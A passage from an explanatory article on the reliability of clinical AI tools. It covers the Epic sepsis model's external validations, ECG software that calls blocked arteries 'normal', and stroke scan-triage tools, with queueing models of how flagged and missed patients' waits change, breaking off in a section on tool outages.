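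Researchers usually judge such scores by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found 0.63. According to Dutta and colleagues, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases in that study at an alert threshold of 6, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, or about 2,700, so the model missed roughly 1,800 cases.

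Much of the gap between the two results came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes record what the hospital charged for and don't show when the illness began, which a doctor at the bedside needs to know.

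Later studies confirmed the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 cases, and found 0.65. Results also varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A dependable warning would be especially useful in these hospitals.

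COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in every hospital within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, largely because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

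This study counted alerts without checking whether they were right, so it provides no evidence that the model missed more emergencies. Many of the alerts may have been accurate in a sense, because patients with severe COVID-19 were very ill. But as Wong and colleagues point out, hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and that response may not suit a viral one. The study does show that a change in patients can make a tool unusable within a month. In this case the hospital acted because nurses complained about the alerts, and they would have had no such reason to complain if the change had made the model flag too few patients.

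### Alerts that followed the doctor

An alert is useful as a warning only if it arrives before the clinician has recognised the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the original model's alerts arrived that early. They noted when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test in 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues then measured the model's accuracy three times, each time with a stricter rule about which scores counted.

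| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition was met and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The bottom row means the model had no value as an early warning. About 5% of all patients had sepsis, as did about 5% of those with an alert, so neither an alert nor the lack of one at this stage should have changed a doctor's estimate of the risk.

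Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the score, which may explain part of the result. The model also had less information earlier in the stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Under the strictest rule, its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Having less data therefore seems to explain much of the decline, and reliance on doctors' actions some of the rest.

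The data came from one medical centre, and some of the supposed moments of recognition may be too early because a doctor can order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical settings and reported that it helped patients. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, by Cull and co-authors, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even without any benefit from the alerts.

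If Kamran and colleagues are right, a hospital that lost the original model would have lost very little early warning, because doctors were already treating most of the patients it flagged. The greater risk was that, while the model was running, a doctor would be reassured by a low score for a patient nobody had yet suspected, even though that score carried no information. None of these studies measured how often this happened.

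### The current sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and each health system can train it on its own past patients. Local training addresses the mismatch between the developer's patients and the hospital's, at least at the time of installation. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

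Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, just after each had installed it. It did better than the original at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases, so the 60% is not a finding about how much the model detects.

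| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases flagged, if those left out count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

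The last row is calculated from the study's figures. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count has not come back, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The tool gives no useful score for them, so a threshold that flags 60% of the other sepsis cases finds only 42% of all cases.

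This would be a patient who arrives very ill while the laboratory is still processing the blood sample. The harm may be limited, because emergency staff are usually examining a new arrival anyway. A crowded waiting room is more worrying, because a triage nurse who uses the list of scores to decide who can wait may mistake a patient without a usable score for one at low risk.

The second row of the table shows why a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. An alert threshold of 37 finds 60% of the scored cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to find the same share. At 37, the tool would miss many of the Michigan cases it finds at 14, even though both hospitals would appear to be running the same tool at the same setting.

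The 60% includes every case in which the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, even if that was days earlier. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises validations for relying on this way of counting. Wong and colleagues also reported that, depending on the site, only 25% to 44% of the individual scores issued in the four hours before sepsis began were above the threshold. A doctor who checked the screen during those hours would usually have seen a score below the threshold.

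The new version does seem to give some early warning. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it detected, the median warning time before clinicians acted was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. A hospital therefore loses more when this version goes offline than when the original does.

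Dutta and colleagues tested the new version without showing anyone the scores, so the alerts could not influence doctors' decisions or the diagnoses used to judge the model. The test covered 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals between March and August 2024. The area under the curve was 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition. With a low alert threshold of 9, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases, half of them at least 3.4 hours ahead. However, it also flagged one visit in five, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

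Easy cases raised that 0.89 considerably. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, whom doctors also find harder to tell apart, the figure was 0.75. Accuracy was also lower in units with sicker patients. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

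The definition of sepsis matters here as much as in the earlier dispute. In the same visits, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases by Sepsis-3, 3,881 by the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and 2,366 by the one behind the government's hospital quality measure. Accuracy changed little or not at all when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but the area under the curve by Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. A separate measure of precision rose at the same time, so part of the drop may reflect a different mix of patients.

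Both teams applied Sepsis-3 by counting an infection as suspected only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom neither the software nor the doctors suspected, and for whom nobody placed these orders, was therefore counted as not having had it. The evaluations leave out these worst failures, so the true share of missed cases could be higher than their figures suggest. They also did not measure whether patients without an alert waited longer for antibiotics because their score was low.

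### When the computer calls an electrocardiogram normal

Conventional electrocardiogram software follows rules written by programmers. Its main rule for heart attacks is to check for ST elevation, a rise in one part of the tracing, but the doctor needs to know whether a coronary artery is blocked. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”*, by Shifa Karim and colleagues, cites evidence that fewer than half of blocked arteries produce the ST elevation that guidelines require. A program can therefore apply its rule correctly and still miss a blocked artery.

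The same mismatch affects doctors who follow the rule. Karim and colleagues cite a review in which next-day angiograms showed a blocked artery in 34% of heart attacks without ST elevation. They estimate that this represents about 170,000 patients a year in the United States. These figures concern the official categories of heart attack, not the computer's readings, but they show how many patients the rule can miss.

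Deutsch and colleagues' study of 2,275 recordings is the main evidence that a "normal" reading can be trusted. They collected recordings from the triage area of a busy Massachusetts emergency department whenever the computer read them as "normal" or "otherwise normal", which means normal apart from something minor such as a slow heartbeat. Cardiologists, who did not know about the study, later gave the official readings. They disagreed with the computer on 74 recordings (3.3%) but did not identify a STEMI in any of them. None of the 2,275 patients left hospital with a diagnosis of STEMI or any other acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions in which the heart's blood supply is suddenly reduced.

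The result partly answers the objection about ST elevation, because the final diagnoses covered more than STEMI. If doctors had recognised a blocked artery later in the visit, they would normally have diagnosed some form of acute coronary syndrome. But 98.6% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and the researchers did not follow them afterwards, so the figures would not include a heart attack that everyone missed.

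Deutsch and colleagues reported a negative predictive value of 100%, with a lower confidence limit of 99.6%, meaning that none of the recordings the computer called "normal" was a missed STEMI. When a disease is rare, this value can be high even for a poor test. If 5 of every 1,000 triage patients had a STEMI and a program called recordings normal at random, its negative predictive value would still be 99.5%. The actual program clearly did better, because random labels would have missed about 11 STEMIs in 2,275 recordings. But the researchers did not collect the recordings that the computer called abnormal, so nobody can calculate its sensitivity from this study.

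Staff in the study showed every recording to a senior emergency doctor immediately, as usual, so the study did not test whether delay was safe. Its conclusion that "normal" recordings could safely wait is inferred from the absence of missed cases.

Karim and colleagues instead started with patients who had a proven heart attack. They collected 42 cases in which conventional software had labelled at least one recording "normal" or "otherwise normal" before the patient's angiogram. In 26 of these cases, the angiogram showed no flow through the artery. The software had labelled the first recording normal in 37 of the 42. Queen of Hearts, a newer program trained on thousands of recordings instead of following written rules, flagged a blocked artery on 34 of the 42 first recordings, including 29 of the 37 labelled normal.

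The series gives no miss rate for either program because of how the cases were chosen. Most came from a teaching blog by Stephen Smith, an emergency doctor and one of the study's authors, and the blog publishes recordings that are interesting enough to discuss. A case also qualified only if Smith had recognised the blockage on the recording. This excluded blockages that left no visible trace, and it favours any program that detects the signs experts look for. Because every patient had a heart attack, the series also could not show how often Queen of Hearts raises a false alarm.

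Robert Herman, another author, works for Powerful Medical, which makes Queen of Hearts. His employment is a reason to wait for independent tests before accepting the paper's suggestion that the new program would significantly shorten the time to treatment, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 37 "normal" readings.

### Whether a "normal" reading can wait

The two studies are compatible. Some of the missed cases in the series came from Marquette 12SL, the program used in the Massachusetts study. It had labelled a recording normal although a main artery at the front of the heart was completely blocked. If, hypothetically, one "normal" recording in 5,000 hid a blocked artery, a study of 2,275 would more likely than not find none. Americans make about 10 million emergency visits a year for chest pain. If the computer called 40% of their recordings normal, as it does at triage in the Massachusetts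 hospital, then at that rate about 800 recordings a year would be labelled normal despite a blocked artery. Neither study was designed to find the real rate.

Deutsch and colleagues want doctors to read these recordings when they see the patient instead of within 10 minutes of arrival. At their hospital, that would spare doctors about 40% of the interruptions for triage recordings.

Smith and others have argued in letters and editorials that a doctor should see every triage tracing immediately. The proposed rule would instead delay a patient with a blocked artery by the time spent in the waiting room, which might be ten minutes on a quiet morning or several hours on a busy night. The "normal" label may also influence the doctor who eventually reads the tracing. Challen and colleagues mention reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal.

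However, the objection assumes that a doctor who looked within 10 minutes would see the blockage. Karim and colleagues write that most emergency clinicians are not equipped to diagnose many of these subtle recordings accurately. If so, an immediate look would often end with the doctor agreeing with the computer, and postponing it would do little harm. But four of the recordings labelled normal in their series met the ordinary criteria for STEMI, which emergency doctors learn to recognise. An early look is most likely to help patients with recordings like these.

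Human readers of electrocardiograms also vary. At a hospital in Northern Ireland, specialist nurses decided over the phone which patients should come in for an emergency procedure to reopen an artery. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* covers 1,464 patients they turned down. The nurses and the computer agreed only 54% of the time, barely more than expected by chance, on whether the recording suggested a heart attack. The nurses suspected one in 53% of recordings between midnight and 6 a.m. and 41% during the day, while the computer's rate hardly changed. According to the study, none of these patients had a STEMI, so the nurses were right to turn them down even though the readings differed. The nurses also heard about the patient's symptoms, which the software does not use.

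Neither Deutsch's study nor the 42-case series measured how much later a patient gets treatment after a false "normal". Karim and colleagues call the delay "axiomatic", which is reasonable if the doctor trusts the label. Their closest evidence is a comparison of Queen of Hearts with the conventional software in eight patients for whom both eventually indicated a heart attack. In the seven with known times, Queen of Hearts did so an average of 69 minutes earlier. The difference was zero in two of those seven and 40 to 150 minutes in the other five. These are intervals between recordings, which Queen of Hearts read long after the event. Doctors may have recognised the heart attack before the conventional software did, or may have repeated the recording because they did not believe the first result.

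That habit of repeating the test offers some protection. A patient with continuing chest pain can have a normal first recording and an obviously abnormal one half an hour later, so a department that postpones the doctor's review could still have a nurse repeat the recording if the pain persists or worsens. The department would need to do this with newer software too. In an earlier validation study, Queen of Hearts detected only 66% of blocked arteries, though that was twice as many as the ST-elevation criteria detected. In 6 of the 42 patients in Karim's series, it rated the first recording, with high confidence, as showing no blockage.

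## How a scan-triage tool moves a missed patient down the queue

A false "normal" on an electrocardiogram leaves the patient waiting until a doctor looks at the recording. Software that sorts brain scans can be worse, because it also puts other patients ahead of the one it missed.

When a stroke triage tool finds a blockage, it sends an alert to the stroke team's phones, where they can also view the images and message one another. It also marks the scan on the radiologist's reading list or moves it to the top, so that the radiologist reads it before the unflagged scans. If the tool finds nothing, it sends no alert and the scan stays among the unflagged ones.

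In a 2022 letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reminded clinicians what these tools are for. Hayes, a company that assesses health technology, stresses in its summary that the software removes no scans from the queue and that a radiologist still reads the unflagged ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* also warns that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage. How soon the radiologist reaches that scan depends partly on how many others the software has flagged.

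### Minutes saved on the way to treatment

The best evidence of benefit comes from four stroke centres in the Houston area. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues switched on Viz.ai's software at one hospital after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. They compared 140 patients treated before the switch with 103 treated after it, all of whom had a thrombectomy (removal of the clot through a catheter). With the software on, the procedure began 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median time from arrival had been 100 minutes.

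Most of the gain, 9.8 minutes, came after the CT scan started. The hospitals introduced the alert together with images on the phone and a shared messaging system, so the trial can't separate their effects. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that messaging helped several teams prepare at once, and that staff may have hurried because colleagues could now see how long things took. A hospital might therefore lose less than 11 minutes if its detection software failed while its messaging still worked, but it might lose more if it had let its old way of calling the team lapse.

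The trial found no difference in disability after 90 days, but it was too small to detect the effect of an 11-minute gain. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a drop far too large for 11 minutes to explain. The later group happened to have fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds, which may account for part of the drop.

The analysis covers only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it leaves out anyone whose blockage went unnoticed until it was too late to treat. The results also do not separate treated patients the software flagged from those it missed, so the 11 minutes are an average over both groups.

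*Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* (Soun, Zolyan and colleagues, 2023) found no improvement in treatment times at a stroke centre of the University of California, Irvine. It compared 439 scans from before the hospital installed the tool, RAPID LVO, with 321 from afterwards. The average time to a radiologist's report fell from 31 minutes to 22, and from 33 to 12 for patients with a blocked artery. But the median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy was 97 minutes before and 101 after, a difference that chance could explain.

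The hospital's routine probably accounts for this. Its stroke team goes to the scanner with the patient and often reads the images there before the alert arrives, so a faster report could save little time. The second period also included the local peak of COVID-19 admissions, which may have hidden a small improvement. If the routine is the explanation, a hospital like this one would also see little delay in treatment when the tool fails.

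Report times at Irvine also fell for patients without a blocked artery, from 30 minutes to 24. Reordering the list can't explain that, since most of these patients were unflagged and should have waited longer. Either the department had become quicker for other reasons or the software changed how people read the scans. The improvement was clear only among residents (doctors in training), and Soun and colleagues suspect that less experienced readers relied on the tool more.

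*Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Dorochowicz, Kacała and colleagues (2026), reports that Viz.ai's software is associated with an 11 to 25 minute shorter time from arrival to thrombectomy. The Houston result is at the bottom of that range. Most earlier studies compared one hospital before and after installation. Stroke centres are always trying to shorten this interval, so such comparisons tend to overstate the software's effect by including gains from other efforts.

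### Which blockages the software misses

The detection rates for Viz LVO given earlier come from a study in a three-tier hospital network between May 2019 and October 2020. It covered 1,822 scans, not the 1,882 patients that Liu and colleagues' review mentions. The software found 49% of all blockages in the second segment of the middle cerebral artery, including 58% of those near the start of the segment and 28% of those farther along. Two of the investigators had received research funding from the manufacturer, which makes the low figures more believable than the high ones.

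Radiologists found 190 blockages in those scans, but the published rates cover only the 142 that were in three locations. The software detected 106 of those 142 (74.6%). If it detected none of the other 48, it found 56% of all the blockages.

Newer studies of other products show the same drop in smaller branches, though its size varies greatly. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* (Mellander, Hillal and colleagues, 2023) tested the software on 400 patients in southern Sweden, half of whom had had a thrombectomy. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested an Aidoc product on 3,031 emergency scans from a ten-hospital region.

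| Software | Larger arteries | Smaller branches |
|---|---|---|
| Viz LVO | 93% in the first segment | 49% in the second segment |
| CINA LVO (Mellander and colleagues) | 87% in the first segment | 13% near the start of the second segment, 0% farther along |
| Aidoc (Andersson and colleagues) | 93% of large-vessel blockages | 76% of medium-vessel blockages |

The table can't rank the products because its last row uses different categories from the other two. *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package*, a study of 796 patients in South Korea, also found that a program called JLK-LVO performed worse when only the second segment was blocked. According to Dorochowicz and colleagues, manufacturers report better detection in smaller arteries with recent versions, but much of that evidence comes from the manufacturers themselves.

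Many of the missed blockages were treatable. In the CINA LVO study, 56 of the 61 blockages in the second segment were in patients who had a thrombectomy. The software also missed all 20 blockages in a part of the internal carotid artery listed in its manual as covered, and all 17 at the back of the brain, which it was not designed to find. When the researchers ran 60 of the scans again, every result was the same, so a second run would not have caught the missed blockages.

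The Aidoc tool was about as good as the radiologists' reports, which detected 87% of large-vessel and 79% of medium-vessel blockages. It found blockages that radiologists had missed in 42 scans, and raised only 11 false alarms. The detection rates for both the tool and the reports are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers reread a scan only if the software or the report had raised a suspicion, so they would have counted a blockage that both missed as a healthy artery.

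The software also gave no valid result for 227 of the 3,031 scans, or 7.5%. If blockages were as common in those scans as in the rest, the tool found about 86% of all large-vessel blockages instead of 93%.

A tool's reported sensitivity can exclude blockages in arteries it doesn't cover. RAPID LVO had a sensitivity of 96% at Irvine, but it covers only the upper internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. Soun and colleagues counted a missed blockage anywhere else as a correct negative. That is a fair test of whether the product works as designed, but a patient with a blockage elsewhere still gets no alert.

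### A model of the reading list

None of these studies measured how much longer a missed patient waits because other scans have moved ahead. FDA researchers have calculated this delay using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). In their model, a radiologist without a triage tool reads scans in the order they arrive. With the tool, the radiologist reads flagged scans first, stopping partway through an unflagged scan if a flagged one arrives and finishing the unflagged scan afterwards.

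The simplest version has one radiologist, scans that arrive at random, and reading times that vary but have the same average for sick and healthy patients.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Mean time to read a scan | 10 minutes |
| μ | Reading rate, 1/S | 6 scans an hour |
| λ | Rate at which scans arrive | 4.8 scans an hour |
| ρ | Load, the share of the radiologist's time that all scans take up, λ/μ | 0.8 |
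| π | Share of scanned patients who have the disease | 10% |
| Se, Sp | Sensitivity and specificity of the tool | 95% and 89% |
| λ₊ | Rate at which flagged scans arrive, [π·Se + (1−π)(1−Sp)]·λ | About 1 scan an hour |
| ρ₊ | Share of the radiologist's time that flagged scans take up, λ₊/μ | 0.16 |

Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a blocked artery. The tool flags 95 of them and also raises 99 false alarms, so it flags about 20% of scans. Reading the flagged scans takes 16% of the radiologist's time.

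Without the tool, every patient waits on average

S·ρ/(1−ρ) = 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 minutes.

A flagged scan waits only for other flagged scans, so ρ₊ takes the place of ρ:

S·ρ₊/(1−ρ₊) = 10 × 0.16 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 2 minutes.

For an unflagged scan, it is easiest to start with the total time from arrival to the end of reading. Without the tool this is S/(1−ρ), or 50 minutes. Flagged scans now take 16% of the radiologist's time, and unflagged ones have to make do with the other 84%, which stretches the 50 minutes to about 60. Taking off the 10 minutes of reading leaves the wait:

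S/((1−ρ₊)(1−ρ)) − S = 10 ÷ (0.84 × 0.2) − 10 ≈ 50 minutes.

A patient whose blockage the tool missed therefore waits about 10 minutes longer than they would without the tool, and 48 minutes longer than a patient whose blockage it found. The tool redistributes the waiting but leaves the average over all patients at about 40 minutes (20% of 2 minutes plus 80% of 50 minutes).

For patients with a blocked artery, this is a very good trade on average. With 95% of them waiting 2 minutes and 5% waiting 50, their mean wait is a little over 4 minutes, a saving of about 36. Thompson and colleagues get the same figure for a tool with a specificity of 88%. (Elsewhere in the paper they mention about an hour for nearly identical settings, which the formulas don't support.)

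However, a group of patients waits less on average only if the tool flags its members more often than it flags scans in general, which here means more than 20% of the time. If the tool found blockages in the second segment at Viz LVO's rate of 49%, those patients would wait an average of 26 minutes, compared with 40 minutes without the tool. At CINA LVO's rate of 13%, they would wait 43 minutes.

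If the tool goes down, everyone goes back to waiting 40 minutes. Patients it would have flagged wait 38 minutes longer, and those it would have missed wait 10 minutes less. In the invented stroke case, the woman's scan never reached the software, so it could not be flagged. If other patients' scans were still getting through, the flagged ones would have gone ahead of hers.

Load matters more than anything else in the model. The next table holds reading time at 10 minutes and the flagged share at 20%.

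| Load | Wait without the tool | Wait if flagged | Wait if missed | Extra wait if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 min | 1 min | 5 min | 1 min |
| 50% | 10 min | 1 min | 12 min | 2 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 2 min | 50 min | 10 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 2 min | 112 min | 22 min |

On a quiet list, the software makes little difference because the radiologist soon reaches every scan. On a crowded list, flagged patients are seen much sooner, but the added delay for missed patients is also longer. A second radiologist reduces both effects. These effects are averages, and individual waits vary widely. At 80% load without a tool, one patient in five doesn't wait at all and about 7% wait more than two hours.

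To estimate how delays affect outcomes, Thompson and colleagues use a pooled analysis of thrombectomy trials in which 3.9% of patients ended up less disabled for every 15 minutes of earlier treatment. If the 10-minute reporting delay for missed patients delayed their treatment equally, two or three in every 100 would be more disabled as a result. If the 38 minutes that flagged patients lose when the tool goes down also carried through to treatment, the figure would be about ten in 100. These estimates may overstate the harm, because faster reports at Irvine did not lead to faster treatment.

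### Urgent conditions without a tool

A reading list also contains emergencies that the software doesn't look for. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the FDA model to several diseases and tools in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. By their count, the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage devices for medical images.

The researchers' main example is a list of brain scans that includes three urgent conditions: a blocked large artery, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain, often from a burst aneurysm) and a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering). For this exercise, they ranked the conditions in that order, with the blocked artery as most urgent. They assumed that each tool had the average accuracy of 12 products cleared by the FDA.

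When only blocked arteries had a tool, patients with a subdural haemorrhage waited longer. Adding a tool for subdural haemorrhage removed that delay and hardly affected patients with blocked arteries. But when the researchers added subarachnoid haemorrhage to the list of conditions without giving it a tool, those patients waited longer instead. The software had in effect put the third most urgent condition ahead of the second because the third had a tool.

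Suppose one radiologist takes 30 minutes to read each scan and works at 80% load. The formulas above then give a wait of 120 minutes for a patient with a subarachnoid haemorrhage when no tools are in use. The tool for blocked arteries adds about 7 minutes, and both tools together add an average of about 24 minutes. If each scan took 10 minutes to read, both tools would add about 8 minutes. Each new tool can look harmless in an evaluation that covers only its own disease, even though the delays add up for other patients.

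As the subdural tool becomes less specific, it mistakenly flags more subarachnoid haemorrhages, which shortens their delay and eventually gets them read sooner than they would be without the tool. Real products may flag these haemorrhages more often than the model assumes, because its accuracy figures come from tools that detect any bleeding inside the skull. The example is therefore more convincing as an illustration of any urgent condition that lacks a tool than as a forecast for subarachnoid haemorrhage.

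Mastrianni and colleagues also compared two ways to order the flagged scans. A hospital can put them all in one group and read them in order of arrival, or rank them by disease, so that a suspected blocked artery goes ahead of a suspected bleed. Ranking saves more time for the top-ranked disease and less for the other diseases that have a detection tool. For a condition that has no tool, the delay is about the same either way.

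Another choice is whether the radiologist breaks off to read a flagged scan or finishes the current one first. In the worked example, finishing first raises the flagged patient's wait from about 2 minutes to S·ρ/(1−ρ₊), or 9.5 minutes, and lowers the missed patient's from 49.5 minutes to 47.6. Interrupting shortens a flagged patient's wait by more than 7 minutes and lengthens an unflagged patient's by about 2. The model includes no other harm from interruptions, such as a radiologist losing track of a half-read scan.

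### A test on real patients

Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to check the version of the model with several diseases. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler model on pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, they analysed 11,252 chest scans at the University of Chicago from before and after the hospital installed a triage tool from Aidoc.

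| | Mean time to report before | Mean time to report after | Observed saving | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The times are for patients who had an embolism. As the model predicts, the tool saved substantial time when the department was busy and hardly any when it was not. A new scan arrived every 2.2 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.2 minutes otherwise. With three radiologists, the load works out to about 95% in working hours and 64% at other times.

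The model's agreement with the study depends on assuming that three radiologists were available. Hospital records did not show the number, and staff estimated three or four. With four, the model predicts almost no time saved in working hours, which would not have matched. The researchers also had to discard 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the total, because the recorded time of the report was earlier than that of the scan. The study supports the model's prediction that load determines the benefit, but it is a weak test of the exact number of minutes saved.

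The study also measured only the patients with an embolism, not the delay to everyone else. That delay was probably tiny, because the radiologists' list held every kind of scan they read and, on the study's figures, the tool flagged only about one in 200. The time saved for flagged patients, spread over all the others, comes to roughly ten seconds each. The 10-minute delay in the worked example requires a list on which one scan in five is flagged, such as a list made up mainly of suspected strokes or one on which several tools flag scans.

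### When a doctor phones the radiologist

The worked example leaves out urgent phone requests. In most hospitals, a doctor worried about a patient can ring the radiologist and ask for the scan to be read at once. The fuller version of Thompson and colleagues' model includes these requests as a separate class that is read before all other scans, with or without the tool. Even when they make up half of all scans, the average time saved for the other patients with the disease hardly changes.

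But the model assigns scans to this class at random, before the software analyses them. It also doesn't let an unflagged scan move up the queue later, as a real patient's scan can if the patient gets worse or the neurologist expected an alert and none came. If the neurologist phones within 10 minutes about every patient with obvious stroke symptoms, none of them will wait 50 minutes, whether or not the software flags their scans. At Irvine the stroke team reads the scan beside the scanner, so the patient's place in the queue may hardly matter.

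The penalty therefore depends on whether the lack of an alert makes doctors less likely to phone. If it reassures them, as over-reliance on the tool would suggest, the software weakens the safeguard against its own mistakes. No study described here recorded these calls.

Several other assumptions could make the waits longer or shorter:

- **Strict order.** The model's radiologist takes unflagged scans strictly by time of arrival. A real one may pick out a scan labelled as a suspected stroke, which shortens the wait for a missed patient.
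- **Steady load.** Scans arrive at a constant average rate in the model. After a road accident or at a change of shift, the load can exceed 100% for an hour, and an unflagged scan then waits far longer than the average.
- **Unchanged reading.** The tool does not alter how long a radiologist spends on a scan. If radiologists read unflagged scans faster because they expect to find nothing, the list moves more quickly, but they may also overlook the blockage when they reach it.
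- **Unrelated scans.** Each scan counts as a separate patient. In practice, a patient may have a second type of scan soon after the first, which gives somebody another chance to notice the problem.

A phone call is most likely when a patient suddenly can't speak or move one arm, because everyone in the room suspects a stroke. Blockages at the back of the brain often cause vaguer symptoms, and Mellander and colleagues note that doctors sometimes overlook them for that reason. CINA LVO and RAPID LVO were also not designed to detect these blockages, so a patient with one may have neither an alert nor a worried doctor to move the scan up the list.

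## What happens when the tool goes offline

In the queueing example, switching off the stroke software returns every patient to the same 40-minute wait. That calculation assumes that only the software stops and the radiologist can still open the scans. In a real outage, the records, laboratory results or scans often become unavailable too. Staff then notice at once, but they have less information. When only the software fails, staff still have everything they need to take over its work, but they may not realise for hours that they need to.

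### How tools disappear

ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology, ranks the year's worst health technology hazards. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks being unprepared for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information, second for 2026. The ranking is expert judgement based on incident investigations, problem reports and device tests, not a count of injured patients. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* lists cyberattacks, natural disasters, vendor outages and internal system failures as possible causes. A single tool can also become unavailable because a data feed breaks or somebody withdraws it.

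| Cause | Do staff know? | How long it tends to last | What else fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | Yes, if the notice reaches the people on shift | A few hours, usually at night | Only what the hospital or vendor has switched off |
| Power or network loss | Usually at once | Minutes to hours | Everything on the same circuit or network, sometimes including phones |
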